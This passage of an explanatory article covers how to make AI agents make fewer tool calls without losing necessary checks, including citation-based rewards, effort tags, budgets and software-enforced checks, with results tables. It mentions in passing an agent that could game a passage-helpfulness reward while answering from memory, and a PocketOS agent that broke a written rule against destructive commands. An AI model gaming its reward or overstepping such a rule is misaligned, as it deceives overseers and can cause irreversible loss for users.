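- The trainer sometimes replaces a cited passage with irrelevant text. If the agent's probability of calling the result helpful falls from 90% to 20%, it earns 0.7. If the probability stays the same, it earns nothing.
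- An AI judge scores how well the cited passages support the final answer. As the agent improves, this score gradually gives way to a reward for being correct.

The resulting agent answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for an agent with the same tools and an ordinary reward. On another set of linked questions, the scores were 78.0% and 67.4%.

The replacement test is like swapping the contents of the program file in the upload example to see whether the agent reacts. But it only measures the agent's verdict on the passage, so the agent could change its verdict and still answer from memory. The method also includes a reverse test. When the agent calls a result unhelpful, the trainer inserts a passage that sounds relevant but may be false, and rewards the agent for finding it more helpful. This could encourage agents to trust plausible falsehoods, which they already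 do too readily.

### Effort levels, budgets and requests for brevity

Users can't change how a developer trained a model, but they can often choose its effort level. Lower effort cuts some calls more than others. In the runs of Claude Opus 4.8 described earlier, it reduced the agent's final review of its work far more than its reading before an edit, so the final check most needs protection.

An effort level works better when the developer has trained the model to use it. Ye and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on GAIA with a low-effort tag in the prompt, before and after training it with a larger penalty for tool calls when the tag was present. They also tried stating a budget for calls.

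| Version | Tasks solved | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| Original model, budget stated in the prompt | 35.4% | 8.50 |
| Original model, low-effort tag | 37.0% | 7.01 |
| Trained model, low-effort tag | 39.8% | 3.42 |

Stating a budget made the agent less successful without saving any calls. The test used one small model, so Claude or GPT might respond differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that an agent will keep to a budget just because the prompt mentions one.

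Even the trained setting was safe only on some tasks. On 2Wiki, another set of linked questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. Most of these questions needed only two facts, so the model had few unnecessary calls to cut and skipped necessary ones.

A hard cap on steps or spending guarantees a saving, but it always cuts the end of the run, where the final test should be. An agent that knows about the cap can reserve a call for the test, but the agents with the broken search tool often treated such a limit as a cue to keep searching until the last moment.

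Requests for brevity can limit either calls or words. A request for fewer calls should make clear that correctness comes first, as OpenAI's suggested line for GPT-5.5 does. A limit on words can also do harm, as the one in Claude Code's prompt did.

Failed calls are worth looking for before limiting the agent. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a system that uses past runs to rewrite the instructions an agent gets for using its tools. With one set of collaboration tools, this reduced calls from 121 to 86 and errors from 73 to 37. With a set of developer tools, calls fell from 176 to 133 and the agent completed as many tasks as before. But the content of its work scored lower, so even this kind of saving needs testing.

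### How to adopt a cheaper setting

The first step is to list the checks the agent must keep. These are the checks whose break-even error rate is below the agent's likely error rate, plus any that protect against an irreversible loss. It helps to write the list before looking at how much the cheaper setting would save.

The next step is to rely on the agent for as few of these checks as possible. The enforced stopping rule worked where a written version had failed, and the PocketOS agent broke a written rule against destructive commands. Ordinary software can enforce several common checks.

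| Check | How software can enforce it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file before editing it | Reject an edit to a file the agent hasn't opened during the run | The agent ignores what it read |
| Test after the last edit | Run the tests when the agent tries to finish, and return any failure to it | The tests don't cover the change |
| Confirm what a deletion will affect | Show a person the target and wait for approval, or delay the deletion | The person approves without looking |
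| Open a source before citing it | Reject citations of pages the agent never opened | The source doesn't support the claim |

In the upload example, the software could run the one-minute test upload after every change to the time limit. The agent wouldn't have to decide whether the test was necessary, and the test would still run at lower effort.

Some checks depend on judgement, such as noticing that a configuration option's name came from an outdated example. The only safeguard for these checks is to use planted errors to test the agent setting that makes fewer calls before adopting it. Both agent settings should attempt the same tasks, with and without the errors, and with the enforced checks in place. The number of errors each setting misses matters more than the number of calls it makes.

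Suppose the current setting averages 12 calls per task and misses 10% of the planted errors, while another averages 7 calls and misses 25%. If 5% of real tasks contain such an error, the 7-call setting misses errors in an additional 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% of tasks. If a missed error is as bad as 100 extra calls, those additional misses are equivalent to 0.75 calls per task, far less than the 5 calls saved, so the 7-call setting is clearly better. At 1,000 calls per missed error, they are equivalent to 7.5 calls per task, and the current setting is better. The two settings are equally good at about 670 calls per missed error.

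The test has to be fairly large to support such a decision. With 100 planted errors per setting, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% is only just distinguishable from chance. If the user can't test that many, it is safer to use the lower setting only for work that is easy to undo and keep the higher one for everything else.

After the switch, the user can leave a random tenth of tasks on the old setting and compare the two groups' logs, especially the share of runs with a final test. Because the tasks are assigned at random, a lasting difference between the groups can't be due to a change in the work, as it might have been in the Claude Code logs. The planted errors are worth keeping too, since a new model or a changed default can make the old results obsolete.
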